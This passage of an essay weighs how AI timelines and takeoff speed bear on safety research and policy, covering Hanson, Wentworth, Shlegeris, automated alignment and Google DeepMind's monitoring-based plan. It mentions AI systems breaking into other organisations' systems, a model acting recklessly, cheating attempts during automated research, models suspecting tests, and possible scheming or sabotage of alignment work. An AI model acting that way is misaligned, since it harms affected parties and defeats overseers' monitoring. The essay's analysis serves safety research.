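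Hanson also expected to see concrete failures before it was too late, and these have appeared. In 2022, he wrote that no machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was not a coup, but it was the kind of concrete failure he wanted to see before people put much effort into safety work. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, but still finds it obvious that current models do things that are misaligned with human objectives.

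The attack also hurt an outsider that had no control over OpenAI's test. Hanson proposes liability insurance for such cases. An insurer can pay for a damaged database, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe as large as those safety researchers fear.

Expert opinion has also moved against Hanson. In 2019, he considered people with long experience of AI research the most reliable source on how close human-level AI was, and said they uniformly thought it was not close. Many people inside leading companies now think it is close. Hanson anticipated this too, and asked how often insiders who see radical potential in their own field turn out to be right. His question is a good reason to want outside evidence such as METR's.

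Progress has been less lumpy than foom requires, and several companies have models of similar ability. Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if a better architecture made a system ten or a hundred times better than its rivals. The largest recent jump, the faster progress of reasoning models, is more than the 10% improvement he would have dismissed, but far less than a hundredfold advantage for one team. But takeoff can be fast without being lumpy, so the lack of big jumps does not guarantee people much time.

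The evidence from jobs is weaker. Hanson studied about 800 US occupations, using workers' ratings of how automated their jobs were. Over twenty years, the kinds of jobs that were automated hardly changed, and automation had almost no effect on wages or employment. He suggested watching for a break in this pattern. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. He sees difficult changes in some parts of the labour market, but this is one economist's judgement, and many of his former colleagues reacted badly to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a camp, "the alarmed", that forecasts a collapse in demand for labour across large parts of the economy within a few years.

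People are also still working out how to track such changes. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks, which researchers have mostly relied on, are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Hanson himself pointed out that a jobs index would help people prepare for changes in the labour market but would not detect an extreme risk early.

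Hanson restated his position in an early 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes. He wrote that if past trends continue, the economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months. He considered a decade plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems. He also changed the date in his historical comparison from the year 1000 to 1500, when people could have done little to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that people in 1500 did not face those weapons within a decade or two, whereas people today may face superintelligence that soon.

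In the comments, Hanson made a good point against foom. His critics could not use an AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners had failed to notice it growing, because it was not yet superintelligent at that stage. He added that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon find out if customers were unhappy. But an AI preparing a takeover might keep its customers happy until it acted. In 2026, companies and evaluators noticed AI research speeding up, but only after a delay, and Anthropic's tests missed the recklessness of Mythos 5. A decade-long takeoff would leave room for many such lapses, unlike one that lasts 18 months.

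### "Long" timelines are no longer long

Toner (2025) recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that the old disagreement about whether to start safety work was about timelines. People with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and that safety research, security and international agreements could take just as long, so work should begin at once. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come within, say, 30 years, and preferred to work on existing harms such as bias and surveillance. Toner considers this a sensible debate for its time. In 2016, one writer needed 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

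Today, "long" timelines often means ten to twenty years. Erdil, whose median date is 2040, is considered a sceptic, though the same forecast would once have been a reason to start preparing.

The shorter wait for AI weakens Hanson's argument by his own standards. He told AI Impacts that the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and that it would be crazy to be wrong by a factor of ten. For a field that takes ten years to build, starting now is too early by that factor if AI is a century away, but on time or slightly early if AI is ten to twenty years away.

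The advantage of saving also shrinks. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, money grows about 130-fold in a century but only doubles in 15 years. Doubling the budget may not make up for 15 years in which nobody trained researchers or learned from failed experiments.

A reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had become short only within tech circles. When someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and said it would not happen in their lifetimes. The reader thought tech circles might be underestimating how hard physics is. Longer timelines remain possible, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models can complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. To justify doing nothing, someone would now have to be confident that AI is many decades away, not just doubt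 that it is near.

### How much of the case for waiting remains

Hanson was right that concrete systems make safety research much more informative. In 2017, when he advised people to wait, nobody could have run Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5. But the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack came from organisations that already existed when it happened. If everyone had waited for such an incident before building expertise, fewer people would have known how to investigate it.

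His worry about crying wolf also remains. He compared AI risk to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts have said for fifty years that its time has come, so people may ignore them when it does. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, similarly complains that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made AI's real harms worse. Marcus was responding to a prominent television interview, so people are still listening so far. But safety researchers can lose credibility if they present a 10% chance of disaster as a prediction, especially if they name a year.

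The appeal to existing institutions is harder to judge. These institutions still work against many ordinary failures, and competition among AI companies is stronger than it would be after foom. However, the economist Roger Myerson worries that AI could concentrate global power and undermine vital political institutions, and that people might discover the harm too late to avert it (Myerson (2026), *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*). AI also weakens law and politics in the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AI may weaken law and politics, they cannot be the whole defence against it.

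Takeoff speed still affects how much safety work people should do in advance. An extremely fast takeoff ("foom") would give them no chance to learn from a first failure, so they would have to do the essential work beforehand. If takeoff is slow, they can leave more of it until they have better models to study. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) similarly thinks people should treat AI as a normal technology until something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past, but should take that possibility seriously now.

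Even Hanson thought some people should always be asking whether the time had come for safety work, and that 10 to 100 of them might be enough to think about future problems in the abstract. Justifying that much work requires only the judgement that AI will eventually matter a great deal. A larger effort is justified only if there is a reasonable chance that the danger will arrive before the work is finished, but this doesn't require a fast takeoff. Someone who thinks foom is impossible but sees a 30% chance of human-level AI within 15 years still has good reason to start a ten-year project today.

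## When does a timeline change what a researcher should work on?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) that whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred changes very few decisions, including which safety project to choose. He accepted that the difference may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival.

### Wentworth's lead-time argument

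Wentworth expected that, at any given time, a competent team could build, test and deploy the best current alignment idea in less than six months. He allowed about 18 months because projects tend to overrun. If takeoff is further away than that, the team doesn't need to start building yet. It should look for better ideas through theory or experiments, whichever it would learn more from. That advice is the same whether AI is ten, thirty or a hundred years away.

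A research group might have to choose between a brilliant newcomer who needs three to five years of study and an experienced researcher who can contribute now but has little room to improve. The timeline affects this choice only if AGI might arrive within about five years. If AGI is further off, the group should invest heavily in newcomers.

When a commenter asked what would change if putting an idea into use took five years, Wentworth answered that he would care a little about the difference between timelines of 10 and 100 years, but still hardly at all about the difference between 30 and 100. So he thought timelines matter when AI has a real chance of arriving before the work is finished. Most forecasters in 2022 were very confident that it would not arrive within 18 months.

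### The rule in numbers

Wentworth's argument suggests that, in general, a forecast matters to a project in proportion to the chance that the deadline arrives before the project is finished. Suppose a project is worth V if it finishes before the deadline and nothing otherwise. If the chance of missing the deadline is p, the project's expected value is V × (1 − p), and the forecast affects only p.

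Take three projects: improving an existing monitoring tool in six months, putting a new alignment method into use in 18 months, and training new researchers in five years. The chance that each will be late depends on the forecast:

- **A typical forecast from 2022.** In Epoch AI's review of forecasts from that year, Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030. This was between the review's averages for formal models (8%) and for forecasters' overall judgement (25%). Spread evenly, it comes to about 2% a year.
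- **A sceptical forecast from late 2026.** According to Patel, Ege Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a chance of around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Spreading these chances evenly gives roughly 5% within six months, 15% within 18 months and 30% within five years.
- **A short forecast from late 2026.** The AI Futures Project's range for expert-beating AI before 2028 is 35–65%. Its midpoint suggests a chance of about 60% within 18 months. Reasonable guesses for the other two periods are 10% and 90%.

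| Lead time | Cotra, 2022 | Erdil, late 2026 | AI Futures Project, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 18 months | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| Five years | 10% | 30% | 90% |

On the 2022 forecast, the five-year project keeps 90% of its value and the six-month project keeps 99%. The longer project is therefore the better choice if, when finished, it would be at least 1.1 times as valuable as the shorter one. Nobody can judge the value of research that precisely, so the forecast would hardly ever have changed the choice, and Wentworth's advice was reasonable for its time.

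On the AI Futures Project's forecast, the five-year project keeps only 10% of its value, so it has to be nine times as valuable as the six-month one to be worth choosing. That would change many choices, including the choice between the newcomer and the experienced researcher. On Erdil's forecast, the five-year project has to be only about 1.4 times as valuable. But even on his forecast, an 18-month project is now more likely to be late than a five-year project was in 2022.

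So timelines now matter under the same rule Wentworth used to set them aside, and the margin he added matters too. If the deadline is the end of 2027, a team that starts in December 2026 has 13 months, which is enough for work that takes six months but not for work that takes 18.

AI may also shorten some lead times. Wentworth noted that putting ideas into use faster would further shrink the period in which timelines matter. AI now writes much of the leading companies' code, so a job that took 18 months in 2022 might take six months. On the short forecast, that would cut the chance of being late from 60% to 10%. New researchers still need years to learn, so automation gives engineering projects a further advantage over training researchers.

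### How much weight do the short forecasts deserve?

Recent experience is a reason to take short timelines seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself all underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found it would have been reasonable to expect what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. However, many forecasters have since revised their dates and may have overcorrected.

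Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) objects to what forecasters have concluded from it. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its results do not show that an AI superhuman at AI research would soon beat experts at everything else, since such an AI might have to wait for data from other fields.

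This is a good objection to the 35–65% range, but it helps some projects more than others. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would put people in an extremely bad position. If so, a method for checking such an AI has to be ready by the time a company puts it in charge of research, even if superintelligence takes another ten years. A project's deadline is the event after which its results would no longer help, and this may come well before superintelligence.

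The short forecast can affect a researcher's choice even if they only partly believe it. Someone who gives it and Erdil's forecast equal weight should expect a 60% chance that a five-year project will finish too late. To be the better choice, that project would have to be about 2.3 times as valuable as a six-month one. Probably only an exceptional idea could meet that standard.

### Helm-Burger's reply

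In *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, Nathan Helm-Burger accepted Wentworth's lead times but rejected his conclusion. He expected mainstream research to produce AGI in about ten years, give or take five. He also saw a roughly 5% chance of "explosive" progress starting within five years, and perhaps a 10% chance of it starting in the five years after that. If it did, a model could improve itself using little more computing power than it needed to run, and people would have at most a month or two before it became uncontrollable.

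Helm-Burger thought this might start outside mainstream research. One group might copy the human brain's abilities without the parts responsible for compassion. Another might find a much more efficient algorithm, which powerful organisations would then use on a large scale. He concluded that mentoring and research that takes many years of sequential work had become less valuable.

A 5% chance of disaster within five years reduces the value of a five-year project by a twentieth, which is too little to change most choices. His argument is better when applied to a particular project he wanted somebody to take on, which was to build a secure environment for testing AI, make it free for academics and publish a set of safety tests to go with it. People would need such an environment eventually, so building it too early would waste little, but building it too late could be disastrous.

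He also pointed out that persuading developers to use it consistently might take time. This is a weakness in Wentworth's estimate, because eighteen months may be enough for one team to build and deploy a safety method but not for dozens of competing teams to adopt it.

Events in 2026 support Helm-Burger's view that secure testing was urgent, although the models that broke into other organisations' systems came from leading companies rather than obscure groups. He may have been too confident about how much a secure environment could achieve. He thought people could safely study even a mildly superintelligent AI in one, because they could slow it down, wipe its memory and examine its internal activity at every step. But a commenter warned that tests of an AI's ethics could become worthless if it realised it was in a simulation. Some of the newest models already often suspect they are being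 tested.

### Projects that need a long time

Another objection to Wentworth is that "look for better ideas" is too vague, because some ideas are worth developing only if there is plenty of time. A commenter called sudo gave the example of defining agency (what it is for something to have goals and act on them), which might be very valuable but is unlikely to produce results quickly. Better containment methods might gain only a few weeks, but could be ready much sooner. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars can produce an impressive demonstration quickly with detailed maps and special road markings, or spend much longer on a system that can drive anywhere.

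Wentworth replied that the most useful foundational work solves problems that block many approaches, so that each step also helps with something more immediate. For example, his work on abstraction began with questions about agency but might also help researchers interpret neural networks. He doubted that work without such wider uses was on the right path.

If he is right, treating a five-year project as worthless until it ends is too harsh. Suppose the project produces a fifth of its value each year, and that under the short forecast the chances of still being in time after one, two, three, four and five years are 50%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Its expected value is the average of those chances, 25% of its full value, compared with 10% if everything depends on the final year. Researchers can make a long project less sensitive to the timeline by producing usable results along the way. But some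 problems can't be divided like this, and a researcher who insists on yearly results may avoid them.

The commenter jacob_cannell thought the time for theory ends much earlier than Wentworth assumed. Other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with flyers. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the important theory probably exists already, and someone who needs five years to become a researcher may be too late to influence the design. On this view, a new idea has to come before the winning team starts to build, although ideas for monitoring a finished system could still help later.

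### Which kind of AI will arrive first?

A timeline may also matter because it suggests what the first dangerous AI will look like. Daniel Paleka argued that AI arriving within ten years would probably resemble current models, while AI arriving in ten to thirty years might not. Much of the research on interpreting neural networks studies transformers, the design behind the leading language models of the time. Paleka thought most of the insights in Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers might not carry over to another design. The value of specialising in transformers therefore depends on which design the first dangerous AI uses, as well as on when it arrives.

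Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but thought forecasters should then directly study which design will succeed first. He thought the date depends on that design, not the other way around. Adam Jermyn replied that a delay could change which design comes first. For example, if people permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, AI would take much longer to arrive, and researchers would have time to invent designs that need less computing power.

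Jermyn's example shows that a timeline can be evidence about how advanced AI will be designed. The leading systems in late 2026 are still large language models, so if advanced AI arrives within two years, it will very probably be built on them. Someone who expects it in 2040 has much less reason to be sure of that. But anyone who can find out about the design directly has less need for a timeline.

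A timeline also suggests who will build transformative AI and under what conditions. Forethought expects that if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI, an intelligence explosion will probably come largely from better software, and the rest of the world will look much as it does now. In that case, a researcher can work with existing companies and models and doesn't need to design a method for an unknown developer.

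Another commenter, ryan_b, thought it unwise to act on a date alone. Suppose a team predicted AGI in five years and needs 18 months to put its best idea into use. Before starting to build at three and a half years, the team should check whether the developments behind its forecast are on track. Those developments may also help it choose what to build.

Thane Ruthenis warned that research into which AI design will succeed first could give AI companies simple, testable suggestions for improving their models, a risk that forecasting dates mostly avoids. Safety researchers may therefore have good reason to keep some research on designs private, even though it would help others choose their projects.

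### Policy has longer lead times

Wentworth's argument is about research, and Zach Stein-Perlman worried that readers would overgeneralize it to mean that timelines hardly matter for anything. He thought that people who work on policy do use timelines to set priorities.

Asked for examples, another commenter pointed to a discussion of very expensive interventions, such as buying up the world's advanced chips or the companies that make them. Wentworth thought the effect would soon fade, because chip prices would rise within months, production would grow within about two years, and new companies would enter the market within about five. He concluded that the purchase would make sense only if AI were roughly five years away or less. So a timeline can also matter when an action is quick, because its benefits may run out before AI arrives.

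Other policies take much longer to prepare. In 2022, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2040, 18 years away. On that forecast, an international agreement that took 18 years to negotiate and put into force had an even chance of being late. If AI had been a hundred years away, the same agreement would almost certainly have been in time. The difference between ten, thirty and a hundred years therefore matters a great deal for policies like this, under the same rule that Wentworth used to dismiss it.

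Ivan Vendrov suggested a different reason why people discuss timelines so much. Far more people are deciding whether to work on AI safety than are choosing between approaches to alignment, and evidence that AGI could come soon often persuades people to join the field. That makes forecasts useful for recruiting researchers, even when they do little to help researchers choose what to work on.

### Could AI systems finish the work?

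Short timelines may weaken the case for slow research less than the table suggests. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that researchers should still pursue ideas that would take people decades to make practical, because AI may take over the work. When AI systems can do alignment research, people will have to tell them what to study. An unfinished theory gives people something specific to ask for, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which questions matter. Nesov has in mind subjects such as decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Monitoring and interpreting language models is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

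In a reply, Charbel-Raphaël accepted that an AI would probably get some use out of even an incomplete theory. But he thought short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on existing systems or policy, and a mistaken theory could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. He also suspected that the argument appeals to theorists partly because it justifies what they already do.

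How much Nesov's argument helps depends on how much an unfinished theory is worth. On the short forecast, a five-year project has a 10% chance of finishing in time. If AI makes the unfinished version worth a tenth of the finished one, the project's expected value rises from 10% to 19% of its full value, and that full value would have to be nearly five times a six-month project's for the longer project to compete. If the unfinished version is worth half of the finished one, the expected value rises to 55%, and the full value would have to be only about 1.6 times the six-month project's.

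These calculations assume that people can trust the AI to continue the work, which is a large assumption when the purpose of the work is to make AI trustworthy. If Lifland and colleagues are right that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, the system that inherits an unfinished theory may have goals that conflict with the theory's success. It could produce a plausible answer with a flaw that people would miss. A less hostile system could do similar damage by persuading itself that a convenient answer was correct, much as Claude Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

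How much people need to trust an AI depends on the work it does. If an AI proves a theorem, people can use a computer program to check every step without trusting the AI. But the program can't check whether the theorem's definition of "agent" fits the systems people are worried about, or whether its assumptions hold in practice. People have to judge this, and it is often the hardest part of foundational research. Benchmarks don't help much either, because nobody has a way to score a theory of agency.

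Nesov's argument is therefore most convincing if the first AIs to do research are honest and capable but have poor judgement about what to study, because clear instructions from people would then help a lot. The argument is much weaker if those AIs are deceptive, because a better description of the problem would not stop them from giving a bad answer.

A theorist who expects AI to take over their research within a year or two could prepare by writing down which questions remain open, why earlier attempts failed and what would show that an answer is wrong, instead of trying to prove one more result. These notes would help people direct the AI and check its work, and they would still be useful to human researchers if AI couldn't do the research until 2040.

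## How does takeoff speed change which safety work is useful?

Shlegeris (2022), of Redwood Research, argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect ...* that takeoff speed changes the basic job of an early safety researcher. In his view, if takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious beforehand than it does now, so most alignment research has to come from the few people who already worry about AI takeover. Those people need to solve the technical problem themselves. If takeoff is slow, AI becomes very important to the economy well before it can take over, and companies meet much of the alignment problem in ordinary products and put many people to work on it. He thinks early researchers should then predict what those people will neglect and work on that.

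Suppose a researcher in 2022 could work either on chatbots that invent facts or on models that behave well only during tests. In a slow takeoff, customers complain about invented facts and companies try to fix the problem, so the researcher should work on models that behave well only during tests. In a fast takeoff, others may not solve either problem in time, so the researcher should choose whichever matters more for the final system.

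Shlegeris's example was a group of techniques that use AI to help people judge AI. In debate, for example, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. He had once assumed that only people focused on alignment would try these techniques, but he came to think that any company with a useful AI would obviously use it to check the next one, at least in a simple way. On this view, early researchers such as Christiano and Irving contributed mainly by working out where the obvious methods would fail. Choosing a project in a slow takeoff therefore requires guessing which ideas will be obvious, to whom, and when.

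A commenter on *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* considers alignment research a top priority whether takeoff is fast or slow. This view is compatible with Shlegeris's argument, which is mostly about which alignment research to do.

### Time to correct mistakes

A slower takeoff allows more rounds of trial and correction. Suppose it takes four months to notice a failure, find a fix, retrain the model and check the result. A ten-year takeoff would allow 30 rounds, an 18-month takeoff four and a six-month takeoff one. If AI cut each round to two weeks, even the six-month takeoff would allow 13.

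Extra rounds of trial and error help only with failures that people can see and survive. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, Irving pointed out that when an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. A slow takeoff therefore makes investigating incidents more valuable, while a fast one favours work on failures that people must prevent the first time.

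People also disagree about how much could be done with the extra time. As Buck Shlegeris understood him in a later discussion, Yudkowsky thinks that even a ten-year pause, with AGI available to help align superintelligence, would not save humanity. Shlegeris disagrees. Another participant thought Yudkowsky would see somewhat better odds in that case, but would doubt that AI companies would use the time for the necessary philosophical work. The difference between a one-year and a ten-year takeoff matters much less to someone who expects the extra time to help so little.

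Governments and courts need time too, and AI can't always shorten it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) notes that more intelligence can't make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates. A country that votes every four years has at least two elections during a ten-year takeoff, but probably none during an 18-month one. If takeoff is fast, people have to agree on most of their response beforehand, for example through rules that take effect once a model shows a dangerous capability.

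Slow takeoff gives institutions a chance to react, but it can also make early policy work obsolete. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that AI will transform the economy and probably society before it becomes superhuman. Laws and organisations designed for today's world might then be irrelevant by the time they are needed. Training officials to understand AI would probably stay useful longer than writing detailed rules for current models.

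### Can one generation of AI align the next?

If AI progress becomes too fast for human researchers, AI may have to do much of the safety research. According to an 80,000 Hours podcast with Cotra, every major AI company's safety plan already relies on using AI to make AI safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how this might work:

1. People build an AI that can do experimental safety research, and confirm that it is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own.
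2. The AI helps them gather evidence about whether a slightly more capable successor is scheming.
3. If the evidence is good enough, they put the successor to work on assessing the next model.
4. They hand over most of the responsibility once AI outperforms people at all the relevant tasks.

If AI systems do the safety research, human researchers could repeat the most important experiments themselves during a ten-year takeoff, but would have to take most of the results on trust during a six-month one. A fast takeoff therefore makes people more dependent on AI research and less able to check it.

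AI can already do some safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance with ideal supervision. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. After five more days, the agents had closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

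Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the study in which Claude reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and, in 60 hours, found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

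However, Anthropic used another Claude model to look for cheating and found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the study. The full report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models. A fast takeoff would make this worse, since new failures could appear faster than people wrote tests for them.

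Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. People can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to judge it from indirect evidence. An AI that learns from human approval may also learn to make mistakes that people don't notice. It may make some mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it.

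Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is about 0.03%. If the same AI designed all five and the tests share a blind spot, the chance could be close to 20%. A developer who wrongly treated the tests as independent could underestimate the risk several hundredfold.

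Conitzer goes further and calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because people would still have to build the AI that takes over the research, and building it well would be their last piece of alignment work. Early research on how to check AI's judgement is therefore especially valuable if takeoff is fast. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training AI on research tasks that people can check and studying whether its good judgement carries over to harder tasks. They also suggest breaking hard judgements into parts that people can assess.

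### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind has tried to prepare for AGI without knowing the date or the takeoff speed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They propose two defences against misalignment. Developers try to train a model that pursues the goals they intend. In case that fails, they also restrict its access and monitor what it does, as they would with an untrusted employee.

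The plan rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | What the plan does because of it | What happens if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will keep coming from today's methods, which use large amounts of computing power and data | Fits safeguards to the way companies already train models | If progress stalls, the danger shrinks. If a new method takes over, many of the safeguards no longer fit |
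| AI will not stop improving at human level | Uses AI to help people supervise AI | People could supervise more of the work unaided |
| Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favours safeguards that are ready at short notice | If there is plenty of time, slower research might have achieved more |
| AI research by AI may greatly accelerate progress | Prepares to give AI more of the safety work | Human researchers have more time to do it themselves |
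| Progress is approximately continuous | Prepares for the next few steps and corrects mistakes along the way | Dangerous abilities may arrive before the safeguards |

Because of the third assumption, Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, meaning safeguards that a company can quickly put in place whenever it needs them. In monitoring, for example, a program that needs little compute typically checks everything a model does and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable AI or to people. The plan leaves out slower research, such as work on a theory of agency, though Shah and colleagues think it is also worth funding.

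Even anytime safeguards take time to install. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, give the example of probes, which monitor a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding probes to Google's products was complicated because they affect many parts of its systems, and the company's early preparation helped. If takeoff lasts only a few months, a company may have to install its safeguards before takeoff begins.

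Approximate continuity means that AI's general abilities don't jump unless computing power, data or research effort also jumps. Progress can still be very fast. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of research in one year and AI made ten years' worth of progress, Shah and colleagues would still call that continuous. Cotra and Piper similarly argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a company could use AI to multiply its research workforce 100,000-fold and develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

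The plan can therefore work in a fast takeoff, but only if safety research speeds up too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates for now, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating data sets. They don't know whether this will last. If AI eventually made capability research ten times as fast and safety research only five times as fast, each year would bring ten years' worth of new abilities but only five years' worth of safety work.

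Shah and colleagues take runaway acceleration seriously partly because of a study led by Ege Erdil, who is sceptical of an early intelligence explosion. The study estimated how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If that number is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it probably overstates how easily an explosion could happen.

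A sudden jump in ability would be harder to handle than fast but continuous progress, because developers could not test their safeguards on the intermediate steps. Shah and colleagues can accept moderate, rare jumps in narrow skills. They found only a few tasks on which models had gone from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. But if AI jumped from chatbots to a system that could do all human work, they would expect to have missed some major problem. They have also left the new risks of superintelligence for later, so developers who reached it in one jump would have no plan for those risks.

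In that situation, monitoring and restricted access might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they would not make it do its best to align its successor. The model might even sabotage the research in ways people could not easily detect. Passing alignment work from one generation of AI to the next therefore depends on the first line of defence, which is training a model that pursues the intended goals.

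In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar still recommended the plan as the best account of their Google DeepMind team's overall vision, but the team's priorities had changed. The team used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works on this directly, partly in case a near-future Gemini model drives AI research. Shah, who heads the team, says in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* that it usually plans three months to five years ahead.

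### What companies do and what they leave undone

Companies now do much of the work that Shlegeris expected of them in a slow takeoff. Irving describes the leading companies' approach as combining training models to have good character, using AI to supervise AI, and monitoring closely. At Google DeepMind, the group that studies how people can supervise stronger AI works mostly on versions of debate. Research on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes a way to train models to report behaviours they learned in training, and a finding that teams of AI agents are less aligned than single agents.

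It is hard to tell how much of this work companies would have done without the people who were worried early. Shah and Farquhar's team exists to reduce existential risk, and Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So some of the research Shlegeris expected from ordinary industry may come from people like them.

The largest gaps concern AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Irving thinks the companies' approach could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent. He recalls that DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. Irving thinks companies neglect theory because they have done so well by trial and error. Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded, uses mathematical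 models and small experiments to look for problems that might appear only above human level.

Companies also lack a reliable test for deception. Shah and Farquhar write that a test a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important but seems very hard to create, while easier tests may not matter much for existential risk. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard evaluations failed to distinguish released models from models researchers had trained to be misaligned.

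People check very little of what AI does inside AI companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

Some of the neglected work is implementation rather than research. Rohin Shah told Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that implementing safety work amid a company's competing demands was harder than deciding what to do. This matters for Shlegeris's advice, because a company can understand a problem well and still not put the solution into its products. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) calls it encouraging that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes.

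### AI capability and change in the outside world

The dangers of AI became much more visible in 2026, yet many forecasters still expect a fast takeoff. Both can be true because Shlegeris's argument depends on how important AI becomes before AGI, while takeoff speed usually refers to what happens afterward. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes a related distinction between "capabilities takeoff", which is how quickly AI itself improves around the time of AGI, and "impact takeoff", which is how quickly its effect on the world grows.

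Older definitions of takeoff can blur the difference between what AI is able to do and how much work it actually does. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, a takeoff ends either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work. The second endpoint could come much later than the first if factories take years to build or the law reserves some jobs for people.

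Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, measures change in the outside world by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year. Two people might agree that AI will go from human level to superintelligence during 2028, but one expects a century of technological progress the following year and the other expects two years' worth. The first has good reason to worry that a country with a six-month lead in AI could gain an overwhelming military advantage. The second can expect other countries to have more time to respond, and might put more effort into regulation and defences against misuse.

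People can also agree about how much AI will change the world but disagree about how capable it will become. Irving thinks people could keep finding better uses for existing models for ten years even if companies stopped training new ones. Someone who expects AI to keep improving rapidly might predict the same economic growth over the next few years, but would worry much more about superintelligence.

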